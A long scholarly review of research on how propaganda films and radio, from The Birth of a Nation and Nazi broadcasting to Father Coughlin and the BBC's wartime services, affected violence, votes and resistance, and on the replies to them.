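D. W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation*, adapted from Thomas Dixon's novel *The Clansman*, opened in 1915. Set during the Civil War and Reconstruction, the film portrays Black men as sexual predators and the Ku Klux Klan, a white terrorist organisation that had died out in the 1870s, as heroic rescuers. Griffith denied wanting to inflame racial feeling, but the film became propaganda for a new Klan. The preacher William Simmons founded it in Georgia that November, timed to precede the film's opening in Atlanta, and placed recruitment notices beside the showtimes in the newspapers.

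In a paper named after the film, the economist Desmond Ang (2023) estimates that 10 million people saw *The Birth of a Nation* in its first two years, about a fifth of the adult white population. The best seats cost $2, forty times the usual price of a film. Advertisements promoted the lavish production and its 3,000 horses but did not mention race. Newspaper readers usually knew which party their paper supported, whereas many people went to the film for the spectacle. Ang found little sign that local racism determined where the film played, which depended mainly on population and the availability of theatres.

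Fewer than 60% of counties had a cinema in 1915, and many cinemas were too small for this film, so distributors sent it round the country as a roadshow, with companies of fifty to a hundred people, including projectionists and a full orchestra. By the end of 1919 it had reached 621 counties. Ang dated the first screening in each county from newspaper advertisements and reports in a trade magazine, then compared racial violence before and after it, controlling for other events in the same state and week.

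### Lynchings, riots and the new Klan

In the month after the film arrived in a county, the weekly chance of a lynching there rose by about 0.11 percentage points, nearly four times the average weekly rate of 0.03%. The chance of a race riot rose by a similar proportion. Across all 621 counties, these estimates imply about three extra lynchings and one extra riot in the first five weeks. They rest on few cases, since only 15 of the counties had a lynching or riot in the year after the film came.

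Neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level, with p-values of 0.06 for lynchings and 0.30 for riots. When Ang randomly reassigned the film's arrival dates 500 times, a rise as large as the real one appeared in only two trials for lynchings but in 37 for riots. The evidence that the film set off lynchings is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it set off riots is weak. Violence followed mostly in places with a history of it, which suggests a coordination effect, in which people who were already hostile learned from the cheering audience how many others agreed with them.

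Ang could not compare Klan activity in the same county before and after the film, because the new Klan hardly existed until 1920. By 1930, 56% of counties that had shown the film had a Klan chapter, against 25% of other counties. But the counties that showed it might have differed in other ways, so Ang used the presence of a cinema in 1914 to predict where the film would go, much as Rubin used distance from Mainz to predict where presses would be. By this method, showing the film raised the chance of a later chapter by 66 percentage points in counties where having a cinema decided whether the film came.

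Two checks support the design. Cinemas that opened after 1918, too late for most of the roadshow, did not predict Klan chapters, and neither did cinemas open in 1914 in Kansas, where the governor had banned the film. Using state membership figures, Ang also calculated a persuasion rate of 18%, or about one recruit for every six white native-born men who saw the film, but the underlying estimate was not statistically significant.

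In *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"* (2023), Robert Kaestner rejects these conclusions, arguing that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and fall and that Ang's analysis is "ill-conceived and poorly executed". Some of Ang's own evidence also suggests that the film was only one cause of the Klan's growth. Klan records and publications show just five chapters before the end of 1919, and membership grew rapidly after the organisation set up a Propagation Department in June 1920, when the roadshow was over. Klan membership rates in Kansas were 50–100% higher than in neighbouring Nebraska and Missouri. Esposito and colleagues found that Kansas newspapers advertised screenings just across the state line, so some Kansans did see the film, but the Klan evidently did not need local showings to recruit.

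The film may have helped most where people had few other ways to organise. Ang's estimate of its effect was more than twice as large in counties with low religious membership as in those with high membership. The film also gave the new Klan its white robes and burning crosses. The original Klan had never burned crosses and had no standard costume.

### Reconciliation between white Northerners and Southerners

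The film ends with white Northerners and Southerners uniting against Black political power. Esposito and colleagues tested whether audiences moved closer together in the same way. They predicted the film's route from that of *The Million Dollar Mystery*, a politically neutral adventure released 231 days earlier that had played in many of the same theatres.

After Griffith's film screened in a county, local newspapers used the phrase "American people" about 66% more often relative to "Northerner" and "Southerner". The chance that at least one man from the county joined the navy in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 3%. The data cover only sailors who later died in service, but the effect also appeared in the months before the United States entered the First World War. Parents became 4.9 percentage points more likely to give a baby a name more common among their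 former enemies.

Racial discrimination rose too. The phrase "White Americans" and job advertisements specifying "White only" each became about 9 percentage points more likely to appear in a county's newspapers in a given month, from averages of 11% and 12%. Esposito and colleagues found effects in both the former Confederate states and the rest of the country. They interpret the film as a common-enemy story, in which hostility to Black Americans gave white people on both sides a reason to reconcile. This is difficult to prove because every audience saw the whole film, so researchers cannot separate the effect of one part of its message from another.

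Newspaper language changed gradually over the months after a screening, so critics had time to reply. But the researchers point out that audiences had few other sources to compare with the film's version of history.

### Measuring schoolchildren's attitudes

Nobody surveyed the audiences of *The Birth of a Nation* in 1915, so the best evidence that the film changed attitudes comes from a later experiment. In 1931 the psychologists Ruth Peterson and L. L. Thurstone arranged for several hundred schoolchildren in Crystal Lake, Illinois, to see it. The Payne Fund, an American charity, paid for the study as part of a series on how films affected children. Peterson and Thurstone published the results in *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children* (1933).

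The children marked whether they agreed with 24 statements, such as one opposing mixed schools under any circumstances, before the film, just after it and again five months later. Their attitudes to Black people became markedly more hostile after the film, and more than half of the change remained at the last test. Few of the children had known any Black people, so they had little experience to set against what they saw. Because the researchers arranged the viewing, the experiment measured the film's effect on viewers but not its ability to attract them. It also included no reply to the film, so it cannot show whether one would have undone the change.

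### The campaign for bans and cuts

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), then six years old, tried to stop the film or have its worst scenes removed. The law allowed such censorship, and in February 1915, the month the film opened, the US Supreme Court had ruled that constitutional guarantees of free speech did not cover films. But the National Board of Censorship, a private body that reviewed films for the industry, approved Griffith's film, and the board's members cheered when he appeared before them.

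The NAACP then had to fight state by state and city by city. In Los Angeles it got the matinee cancelled, but the premiere went ahead that evening. Chicago banned the film only briefly, but Ohio's censors kept it out for a year and a half. Kansas was the only state to keep it out for the whole roadshow. Elsewhere, courts usually overturned local bans. Officials in some cities, including New York and Boston, demanded cuts, but these left the plot intact. Griffith answered with a pamphlet, *The Rise and Fall of Free Speech in America* (1916).

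In Boston, exhibitors followed some screenings of *The Birth of a Nation* with a reply, a short film about Hampton Institute, a Black college in Virginia. The reply therefore reached people who had just watched the propaganda. But it showed only a few minutes of students at work, after a three-hour epic with an orchestra, and the same exhibitors decided whether to show it.

### The answering films

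The NAACP discussed making its own film but could not raise the money. Emmett Scott, who had been secretary to the Black educator Booker T. Washington, then backed a separate project, *The Birth of a Race*, whose promoters sold shares to the public, including many Black buyers. White backers gradually took control of it. The film finally opened in Chicago late in 1918. It combined Bible scenes with a story about a German-American family divided by the war, and it failed with critics and audiences. Griffith's film had by then been touring for more than three years. Ang puts its gross receipts from the initial run at between $20 million and $100 million.

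Oscar Micheaux, a Black novelist and former homesteader, made films on far less. He had financed his first feature by selling shares, many of them to white farmers around Sioux City, Iowa. *Within Our Gates* (1920) reversed Griffith's story, showing a white mob lynching a Black family and a white man trying to rape a Black woman. Chicago's censors at first rejected it, fearing another riot like the one that had killed 38 people in the city the previous summer, then allowed it with cuts. Some theatre owners in the South refused to show it. It played mostly in theatres for Black audiences, so few of the white people who had cheered Griffith's Klan saw it.

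## Radio in Germany and the United States, 1923–1942

A speaker on the radio needed a transmitter but, unlike Micheaux, did not need a willing theatre owner in every town. People could also hear an opponent without leaving home. In Germany the state decided who could use a transmitter. In the United States hundreds of private stations sold airtime to speakers who could pay, until their trade association told them in 1939 to stop selling it for controversial subjects.

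### The Weimar government's monopoly

Regular broadcasting in Germany began in Berlin in October 1923. In its first years it carried music, lectures and entertainment but no party politics. In 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy since 1919, introduced political news that favoured its own side. The Nazis and other nationalists had forced a referendum on war reparations, and ministers spoke against it on the radio that autumn. The government gave neither the Nazis nor the Communists airtime to reply. Franz von Papen, who became chancellor in June 1932, relaxed this restriction enough for the Nazi organiser Gregor Strasser to give a talk that month, but the Communists stayed off the air.

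The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.2% in September 1930. Adena and colleagues estimate that it would have reached 22.3% if nobody had been able to listen to the radio.

To reach that figure, they used signal strength to predict the share of households in each place that would subscribe, then related this share to the change in the Nazi vote. Because the prediction depends only on reception, it leaves out people's own reasons for buying a set.

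The government's broadcasts therefore slowed the Nazis' growth without stopping it. The Nazi vote rose sevenfold in two years and doubled again by July 1932, even though the broadcasting monopoly favoured the republic. The monopoly also made radio easy to take over. In 1932 Papen's government brought the regional broadcasting companies under closer state control, so Hitler inherited a centralised system when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933.

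### Five weeks of Nazi radio

The election of 5 March 1933 was the last in which other parties could compete. During the campaign the Nazis broadcast Hitler's speeches across the country, and Joseph Goebbels, the party's head of propaganda, introduced some of them with descriptions of the crowd. The opposition parties had no access to radio. The Nazis won 43.9% of the vote, and Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the party would have won 41.0%.

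| Election | Who controlled political broadcasts | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio | Effect of radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% | −4.1 points |
| March 1933 | Hitler's government | 43.9% | 41.0% | +2.9 points |

The reversal in radio's effect on voting is the best evidence that the broadcasts themselves mattered. Towns with good reception heard the republic's version of events in 1930 and the Nazis' version in February 1933, from largely the same transmitters. If these towns had differed only in being richer or more Catholic, that should have pushed their votes the same way at both elections.

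Wang, an economist who compared persuasion rates across studies, lists Adena and colleagues' rates as 36.8% for the Weimar broadcasts and 8.9% for the Nazi broadcasts. These rates measure success with different groups, so they don't show that the republic's broadcasters were four times as skilled. In 1930 the republic's broadcasters had only to win back people who would otherwise have voted for an extremist party, whereas in 1933 the Nazis had to convert the majority who were not going to vote for them. Radio took 4.1 points from the Nazis in 1930, nearly a fifth of the vote they would otherwise have had. In 1933 it gave them 2.9 points, only about a twentieth of the vote they would otherwise have missed. The Weimar government had also been broadcasting political news for more than a year, and the Nazis for five weeks.

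The Nazis had no access to radio in the 1930 election, and their opponents had none in 1933, so the figures show what radio can achieve when one side monopolises it. They also compare having radio with not having it. Nobody knows how Germans would have voted if both sides had been on the air.

### Terror and press bans

Radio was only one of the Nazis' advantages in March 1933. An emergency decree of 4 February let the government ban newspapers and meetings. Later that month Hermann Göring, who controlled the Prussian police, enrolled tens of thousands of Nazi stormtroopers and other paramilitaries as auxiliary policemen. After an arsonist burned the Reichstag, the parliament building, on 27 February, President Paul von Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties. The police then arrested thousands of Communists, shut their newspapers and suspended many Social Democratic ones.

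These measures probably explain much of the rise in the Nazi vote from 33.1% in November 1932. By Adena and colleagues' estimate, factors other than radio account for 7.9 points of the 10.8-point rise. If the terror frightened people equally everywhere, it raised the vote equally in towns with good and bad reception, so comparing those towns removes its effect. The comparison would be biased only if stormtroopers were more violent where reception was better, even after allowing for town size, past votes and the other differences the researchers measured.

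Terror may also have made the broadcasts more effective. Voters who had just lost their usual newspaper had little to weigh against what they heard. News of mass arrests could also frighten listeners who did not believe the justification for them, which would be a coordination effect. The estimate of 2.9 points comes from a country where the police were silencing the opposition, so radio might have done less for the Nazis in an ordinary campaign.

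### Hitler's speeches in person

Before 1933 Hitler reached voters mainly through rallies, and he held hundreds of them. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) measures the effect of his speeches on the vote in five national parliamentary elections between 1928 and 1933. Because Hitler's staff chose where he spoke, the places he visited might already have been moving towards the Nazis. Selb and Munzert therefore compared changes in the vote in those places with changes in similar places he did not visit.

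A study of Hitler's campaign speeches found that they made hardly any difference at the parliamentary elections. The exception it found was the presidential runoff of April 1932. IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise* explains that this campaign lasted only a month and that Hitler's 84-year-old opponent, Hindenburg, made no public appearances. Hitler gained one to two percentage points in areas where he held rallies, but still lost by 16 points. Hindenburg's side had access to radio, which the government had denied to Hitler.

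According to a press release from the Hertie School, the Berlin university where Munzert worked, the researchers concluded that people should be sceptical of the idea that charismatic leaders are key to the rise of right-wing populism. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because comparing visited and unvisited places cannot detect an effect Hitler had on both, for example through newspaper reports or talk of his tours by aeroplane. By March 1933 his speeches were on the radio, so people could hear him without a visit.

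Hitler's rallies also often drew people who already supported him. Nazi marches passed people's windows whether they were interested or not, and seem to have had more effect. In Hamburg, the marches raised the party's average vote, although some neighbourhoods turned against the Nazis after seeing them.

The historian Clemens Zimmermann (2006) was sceptical for a different reason. He studied Nazi media policy from the audience's side and argued that accounts centred on propaganda overstate its influence, because listeners wanted entertainment and the regime had to supply it. Goebbels seems to have recognised this, since in March 1933 he warned the heads of German radio above all not to be boring. Zimmermann's argument can be reconciled with Adena and colleagues' results. An effect of 2.9 points matters in a close election but is far from mass conversion, and people who tuned in for dance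 music would still have heard some of the speeches.

### Joining, denouncing and refusing

Elections offered no choice after March 1933, so Adena and colleagues studied people's behaviour instead of votes. They found that places with better radio reception enrolled more new Nazi Party members in the early months of the dictatorship. Listeners may have joined without coming to believe in Nazism. Civil servants and others who wanted to keep their jobs had good reason to join once they thought the regime would last, which they heard on the radio every day.

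In the later 1930s and during the war, letters to *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews both increased with exposure to Nazi radio. *Der Stürmer* was an anti-Semitic weekly that printed readers' denunciations of Jews and of people who associated with them. The letters are better evidence of what ordinary people wanted, because readers chose to write them. Officials carried out the deportations, and the number of people deported also depended on how many Jewish residents had not yet managed to emigrate.

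Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio increased anti-Semitic acts most in towns with a strong history of anti-Semitism, and reduced them in towns with little such history, where listeners seem to have rejected the message. They measured this history using records such as medieval pogroms and votes for anti-Semitic parties before the First World War.

This backfire differs from the one Nyhan and Reifler reported and later failed to reproduce, since people were reacting to propaganda and not to a correction. It gave the regime's opponents little help, because people in towns that disliked the broadcasts had no station, newspaper or party through which to organise against them. The regime also made listening cheaper by selling the *Volksempfänger*, or "people's receiver", for 76 marks from August 1933. By the start of the war, a majority of households had a set. Many could pick up foreign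 stations at night, so the regime made listening to them a crime in 1939.

### Father Coughlin's network

American radio offers a better test of the equal-access argument because many more people could get on the air. About 40% of American families owned a radio by 1930 and about 80% by 1940. The government licensed stations but did not write their programmes. The two big networks, the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) and the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS), competed with hundreds of local stations.

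Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in suburban Detroit, began broadcasting on a local station in 1926. His early programmes were religious, and some were for children. When the Depression began he turned to politics, blaming bankers and communists for the country's suffering. CBS began carrying him nationally in 1930 but dropped him in 1931, after he refused to tone down his attacks.

Coughlin then built his own network by buying airtime from individual stations. Stations often gave religious speakers free time, but he preferred to pay because he believed it kept him in control of his broadcasts. By 1936 he was on 33 stations. Listeners covered the cost with small donations sent with their letters. He received an average of more than 10,000 letters a day and had to hire more than a hundred clerks to open them.

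Coughlin's audience is usually estimated at 30 million a week, but that may be too high. The estimate rests on a Gallup poll from April 1938, in which 27.5% of respondents recalled listening regularly before the 1936 election. That share of the roughly 80 million adults is about 22 million, and the total reaches 30 million only if children listened almost as often as adults. In March 1936 Coughlin's own weekly newspaper, *Social Justice*, put the figure at 12 to 15 million. Any of these audiences would have made him one of the most popular speakers on American radio.

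At first Coughlin supported President Franklin D. Roosevelt, with the slogan "Roosevelt or ruin". But Roosevelt did not adopt Coughlin's plans for the banks and the currency, and by 1936 Coughlin had changed the slogan to "Roosevelt and ruin" and helped to found the Union Party, which ran Congressman William Lemke of North Dakota for president. Wang classified every mention of Roosevelt in the surviving transcripts and found that about 66% were favourable and none hostile in 1933, while almost 80% were hostile and none favourable in 1936.

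### The 1936 election

Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, used signal strength to measure how much support Roosevelt lost because of this change. Coughlin's stations were mostly in big cities, so Wang used the Irregular Terrain Model to calculate each county's signal twice, once with the real landscape and once with a perfectly smooth earth. The smooth-earth signal depends on the transmitter's power and its distance from the county. Two counties with the same smooth-earth signal should therefore differ in reception only because of the hills between them and the station. Wang also adjusted for each county's own height and ruggedness, since hilly counties might vote differently.

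Wang's doctoral thesis, *Technology, Media, and Political Change* (2020), describes the checks in detail. After these adjustments, three of 17 county characteristics from 1930 still differed with reception: the shares of elderly people, unemployed people and families with a radio. Wang therefore controlled for all 17. Coughlin's signal in 1936 did not predict how a county had voted in any presidential election from 1920 to 1932, before he turned against Roosevelt. Reception of NBC and CBS stations that did not carry Coughlin had no clear effect on the 1936 vote, so radio in general does not explain the result.

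Roosevelt's share of the vote was 2.4 percentage points lower where Coughlin's signal was one standard deviation stronger. The Republican candidate, Alf Landon, gained about 2.0 of those points, and third parties gained only about 0.4. Coughlin's own candidate benefited mainly in the quarter of counties with the largest Catholic share, where Roosevelt lost about 3.4 points and third parties gained about 1.5.

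Roosevelt's estimated loss was slightly smaller, at 1.5 to 2.1 points, in comparisons of neighbouring counties with nearly the same smooth-earth signal but different actual reception. All these figures leave out the South, where Coughlin had no stations and few Catholics lived. With the South included, the loss falls to 1.4 points and is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

Wang's persuasion rate for Coughlin is 28.1%, with a standard error of about 9 points. The calculation uses the formula from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, with voting against Roosevelt as the behaviour:

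- A signal one standard deviation stronger lowered Roosevelt's vote by 2.4 points.
- It raised the share of people who listened regularly by 12.1 points, according to the 1938 poll.
- Without Coughlin, Wang estimates, 70.7% would have voted for Roosevelt, so that was the share left to convince.
- The rate is 0.024 ÷ (0.121 × 0.707), or about 28%.

The 70.7% figure assumes that every county had the weakest signal in the sample, and it is hard to believe. Roosevelt's actual share was 58.4%, so the figure implies that Coughlin cost him 12 points. But only about 30% of the poll's respondents outside the South said they had listened regularly. If Coughlin had turned 28% of the would-be Roosevelt voters among them, the loss would have been about 6 points. The persuasion rate hardly changes with a lower starting share. At 65%, it would be about 31% instead of 28%.

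The estimate of listening matters more. The poll asked people in 1938 to remember what they had listened to in 1936, and it recorded only their state, not their county. It also left out Coughlin's occasional listeners, so the rate is too high if some of them changed their votes too. Wang's estimate for highly Catholic counties, 38.3%, uses the same listening figure.

Coughlin did not change the result. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states, and Wang calculates that he would have lost only one more, New Hampshire, if Coughlin's signal had been one standard deviation stronger everywhere. Lemke received less than 2% of the national vote. Coughlin had promised to leave the air if he could not deliver nine million votes for Lemke. He did leave, but returned after about two months.

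### Nazi sympathisers and war bonds

By 1938 Coughlin was attacking Jews openly. His magazine, *Social Justice*, serialised the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery presented as a Jewish plan for world domination. He also supported the German-American Bund, the leading pro-Nazi organisation in the United States, on the air.

Wang found from records of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that 54 cities had a Bund branch in 1940. Cities where Coughlin's 1939 signal was one standard deviation stronger were more likely to have one, by about 9 percentage points in the thesis and 10 to 12 in the published appendix. This is a large difference, since only about 6% of the cities in the comparison had a branch. Wang found no such difference for branches of the Bund's predecessor, the Friends of New Germany, in 1934, when Coughlin was less openly anti-Semitic. But fewer than 2% of the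 cities had one of these earlier branches, so the check could have missed a modest difference.

Counties with better reception also bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War. In 1944, sales per person were 17% lower where Coughlin's 1939 signal was one standard deviation stronger. Coughlin had fiercely opposed American entry into the war, and the difference persisted more than two years after the United States joined it. Bond sales are better evidence about the general public than Bund branches, which a few committed people could found.

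Evidence that the broadcasts affected later attitudes to Jews is weak. In surveys between 1964 and 1992, people in counties with a stronger 1939 signal rated their feelings towards Jews about one point lower on a scale of 0 to 100. The difference was not statistically significant between counties in the same state, and many respondents had moved or been born since the broadcasts.

### Replies on the air

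Opponents answered Coughlin on the radio. In March 1935 Hugh Johnson, who had run one of Roosevelt's main recovery agencies, attacked him in a speech carried by NBC. The network then gave Coughlin free time to respond, which put him back on a national network for an evening. In October 1936 John Ryan, a priest and economist well known for his campaign for a living wage, defended Roosevelt against the charge of communism in a radio speech for the Democrats. As a priest, Ryan had some of the authority with Catholics that Glaeser and Sunstein look for in a surprising validator, but his support for the New Deal, Roosevelt's economic programme, was not surprising.

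Roosevelt himself was the most effective answer to Coughlin, since he was a gifted broadcaster and both big networks carried him. But Wang's method cannot measure how much support Roosevelt won back, because his talks reached almost every county and so raised his vote both where Coughlin's signal was strong and where it was poor. Coughlin still gained 2.4 points from better reception in a country where people could easily hear the other side, which shows that the replies did not eliminate his influence, but not that he was more persuasive than Roosevelt overall.

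Coughlin's listeners may also have been harder to reach. Using a Gallup poll from April 1939, Wang found that in states where Coughlin's signal was one standard deviation stronger, people were 30 percentage points less likely to follow radio news regularly and 15 points less likely to read a daily paper. Other differences between states must explain part of these gaps, since the same difference in signal had added only about 12 points to his regular audience in 1936.

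The most direct reply to Coughlin came in November 1938. After mobs in Germany destroyed synagogues and Jewish shops in the Kristallnacht pogrom, he told listeners that Nazism was a defence against communism, which he blamed on Jews. As soon as he finished, an announcer on the New York station WMCA told the audience that he had made errors of fact. The *New York Times* thought this was the first time a station had gone beyond its usual disclaimer and disputed a speaker's claims.

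The correction reached the same listeners within minutes, so it met the conditions of attention and timing as well as any reply could. Nobody measured whether it changed their minds. WMCA then refused to carry Coughlin unless he submitted his scripts in advance, and in December thousands of his supporters picketed the station, some chanting "Heil Hitler". They were protesting against the refusal more than the correction, but their numbers show that the correction had not won over the whole audience.

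### Closing the stations to Coughlin

More than 1,600 Americans wrote to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licensed stations, about Coughlin, most of them in 1938 and 1939. Some demanded that it take him off the air and others that it protect him. The law forbade the FCC to censor programmes. Its predecessor had got around the same restriction in 1931 by refusing to renew the licence of a Los Angeles station owned by Robert Shuler, a preacher who attacked judges, Catholics and Jews on the air. The FCC could not do the same to Coughlin, because he held no licence and rented time on other people's stations.

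In July 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' trade association, adopted a new code. It told members not to sell time for discussing controversial issues, except to candidates and parties at elections, but to provide it free. The broadcasters argued that otherwise the side with more money would be heard more. A decade later the FCC turned a similar idea into federal policy as the Fairness Doctrine.

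Many people believed that the broadcasters had written the code with Coughlin in mind, and it directly restricted his practice of buying airtime. He could still have accepted free time, but the stations would have chosen when he spoke and who answered him. The association represented only about half of the country's AM stations, yet almost none would sell to him after his contracts ran out, and he was off the air by the end of spring 1940. The code succeeded where CBS had failed in 1931 because so many stations refused to sell to him at once that he could no longer simply buy time elsewhere.

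Coughlin still had his newspaper, *Social Justice*, which went on blaming Jews for the war after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In 1942 the federal government barred it from the mail under the Espionage Act of 1917. The Church could have acted earlier, but Coughlin's first bishop, Michael Gallagher, protected him until Gallagher died in 1937. Gallagher's successor, Archbishop Edward Mooney, disapproved of the broadcasts but moved slowly. According to Mirror News' *A Look Back at the History of Father Coughlin*, Mooney ordered him on 1 May 1942 to give up all activities outside his parish. Coughlin chose to remain a priest and obeyed.

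It took gatekeepers to end Coughlin's career. Neither criticism from Johnson, Ryan and Roosevelt nor a crushing election defeat kept him off the air for more than a few weeks. But his critics' speech changed what the gatekeepers were willing to do. A department store that advertised on a Newark station told Roosevelt that it could not renew its contract because customers offended by Coughlin's broadcasts there were threatening a boycott. Station owners who had been happy to take his money in 1936 now had to weigh it against lost advertising, pickets and the risk that the government would step in.

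Taking Coughlin off the air did not immediately end his influence. In Wang's thesis, counties where Coughlin's 1936 signal was one standard deviation stronger gave Roosevelt 2.4 points less of the vote that year, about 3.0 points less in 1940 and 3.4 points less in 1944, when Coughlin had been off the air for four years. The broadcasts may not explain all of this growth, since opposition to the war may have been higher in those counties for other reasons. However, Wang said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021) that survey respondents kept linking the Democrats with communism and with getting the country into the war, as Coughlin had. The gap in the Democratic vote shrank after Roosevelt's death in 1945 and had disappeared by 1972.

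## Foreign broadcasts into dictatorships, 1940–1991

Coughlin's critics could answer him on stations in the same country, but a dictatorship decided what every domestic station carried, so a reply usually had to come from abroad. Opponents could reach listeners through foreign transmitters, which no censor in Rome or East Berlin could switch off. The regime could still try to keep people from listening by jamming the signal or punishing anyone who tuned in.

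### The BBC in occupied Italy

In 1939 the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) started an Italian service, which Italians called Radio Londra. Allied troops landed in Sicily in July 1943 and had freed the south by the end of September. Germany held much of the rest until 1945, with the help of Italian forces loyal to the fascist leader Benito Mussolini. According to the American Economic Association's *Radio war* (2020), about 200,000 Italians fought the German and fascist forces as partisans.

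By then Radio Londra was on the air for more than four hours a day, reporting the war accurately and attacking fascist propaganda. After many bulletins the announcer read out coded phrases, such as "The hen laid an egg", each understood only by one partisan group and its British contacts. These messages told partisans where aircraft would drop weapons or which areas the Allies were about to bomb.

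*War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) used sunspots to measure the effect of the BBC's wartime broadcasts to Italy. The transmitters were about 800 miles away, so their signal reached Italy by bouncing off the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that the sun's radiation charges with electricity. The BBC's medium-wave signal usually arrived weaker when there were more sunspots. The size of the change depended on a town's distance from the transmitters, so reception could improve more in one town than in another for reasons unrelated to the war. Most signal-strength studies rely on hills blocking the signal in some places, but hills made no difference to a signal coming down from the sky.

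The economists calculated each town's reception for each month, using software designed for the Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster. They compared each town with itself in other months, after removing changes that affected all towns in the same month. Their data covered 5,873 municipalities for up to twelve months around the liberation of the provincial capital, giving 66,197 monthly observations.

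Nobody kept a monthly record of partisan attacks, so the study counted reprisals instead. It used an atlas by Italian and German historians to identify episodes in which German or fascist forces responded to resistance by killing at least one person. A signal one standard deviation (5.4 decibels) stronger raised the number of episodes by about 0.16 per town per month, three times the average of 0.05. A statistical model better suited to rare events put the increase at almost twice the average. But no town's predicted signal changed by more than about 5 decibels between one March and the next, so most towns never experienced a change of a full standard deviation.

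Civilians suffered most from these reprisals. The number of episodes with civilian victims rose by more than four times its average, and the number with partisan victims by about twice its average. Partisans attacked and then hid, and German units took revenge on unarmed villagers.

Gagliarducci and colleagues tested whether chance could have produced the result by replacing the wartime sunspot figures with figures from later decades 1,000 times. Only about one replacement in a thousand gave an effect as large as the real one. Another check was less reassuring. Reception should not have affected violence unrelated to resistance, such as killings by retreating troops. The estimated effect on such violence was not statistically significant, but relative to the average for each kind of violence, it was nearly as large as the estimated effect on formal retaliations.

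### Orders or persuasion?

Several findings suggest that the BBC's instructions to partisans mattered more than its counter-propaganda. Resistance rose only while reception was good, whereas people won over by the broadcasts should have kept resisting after the signal faded. Once the economists took current reception into account, reception over the previous two or four months made no difference. The effect was also stronger in the months around a province's liberation, when the Allies most needed help, and weaker when Allied aircraft were bombing German-held infrastructure, perhaps because the BBC had warned partisans to stay away.

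Towns with a stronger wartime BBC signal did not vote differently in the elections of 1946, 1948 or 1953. Gagliarducci and colleagues conclude that the BBC coordinated the partisans but probably did little to turn other Italians against the regime.

The study's evidence for coordination is better than its evidence against persuasion. It presents the election results only as correlations, and the estimates are very imprecise. The Communist share in 1946 averaged 17%, and the standard error was 2.8 percentage points for each decibel of signal. The monthly analysis compares each town with itself, which removes the effect of any opinions people had formed over years of listening before the study began. It shows that a few months of better reception did not produce lasting resistance, but it cannot show how Italians would have felt about Mussolini if they had never heard Radio Londra.

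### Bombs and broadcasts in Germany

The BBC's German service had no network of armed brigades to direct, so if it increased resistance in Germany, it probably did so by changing what people believed about the war. In *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2020) studied the service together with the Allied bombing, which British commanders hoped would break civilian morale.

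The economists measured resistance from the records of the People's Court, which tried political crimes. Almost 2,000 people stood trial there in 1943 and 1944. Some had plotted to kill Hitler, but others had only spoken as if Germany would lose. The economists dated the start of each defendant's resistance and matched the dates with monthly bombing in 936 towns. They predicted BBC reception from the terrain between each town and the transmitters in south-east England.

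The towns that Allied commanders chose to bomb first might have been more rebellious anyway, so the economists used differences in wind. Strong winds reduced the distance bombers could fly with a full load, so on windy days crews tended to attack towns closer to their English bases. Some towns therefore received more bombs than others in a given month for reasons unrelated to local politics.

Radio alone had little effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in BBC signal strength raised resistance by 0.32%, an estimate significant only at the 10% level. Doubling the tonnage of bombs raised the number of new cases of resistance by 4.8%. The two were more effective together. Doubling the bombing raised resistance by 8.3% in towns with the best reception but made almost no difference in towns with the worst.

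One likely reason is that the bombing let people check what they heard. Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, had boasted that people could call him Meier if a single bomb fell on Berlin. Berliners later called the air-raid sirens "Meier's trumpets". The BBC admitted British defeats, which made its reports of German ones more believable. People in a ruined city could also see that their government had misled them.

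A 1945 survey by American officials of more than 3,700 people in 34 German cities supports this explanation. Where the BBC signal was one standard deviation stronger, people were 10.1% more likely to say they had listened to the BBC and 21.8% more likely to call the German government's information biased.

The estimates hardly changed when Adena and colleagues allowed for the number of arrests, which suggests that more arrests after air raids don't explain the pattern in the court records. But defeatist talk counted as a crime, so some defendants may only have repeated the news from London. That would still show that they believed it, but not that they were ready to act against the regime.

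The economists also calculate that a BBC signal one standard deviation stronger would have produced as much resistance with about 25% less bombing, which might have saved 112,000 lives. The calculation is too simple, because the Allies also bombed to destroy factories, railways and fuel plants. Resistance never came close to a mass uprising, so even if the percentages are right, the effects were small changes in something very rare.

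### Jamming and penalties for listening

Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany both punished people for listening to foreign broadcasts. From 1941, Italians caught listening to the BBC faced two months in jail, a fine of 1,000 lire and confiscation of their radio. Germans faced prison for listening and death for passing on what they had heard, and every radio in Germany carried a warning sticker.

Both regimes also jammed the broadcasts, transmitting interference on the same frequency to make a programme hard to follow. In 1940 the Italian government set aside 60 million lire for jamming stations in the main cities. Germany installed jammers too, apparently with little success.

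Many people listened anyway. In a survey the Allies commissioned in Sicily in late 1943, 61% of respondents said they listened to the BBC, on average 18 times a month. About half the Germans questioned in 1945 said they had begun listening to Allied radio before or during the war. People talking to the victors had reason to exaggerate, but the regimes' officials also worried about foreign broadcasts. The Gestapo, Germany's secret police, estimated that about a million people heard the BBC's Christmas programme in 1941. An Italian fascist police report called for radios that could receive only one Italian station.

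Adena and colleagues also found that Germans listened to signals well below the quality engineers normally treat as acceptable. In wartime people evidently wanted reliable news enough to put up with the noise and the risk. The Italian regime kept listeners more with its music than with its news. Of the Sicilians who tuned in to fascist or German stations, 66% were interested in the music and only 7% in the news.

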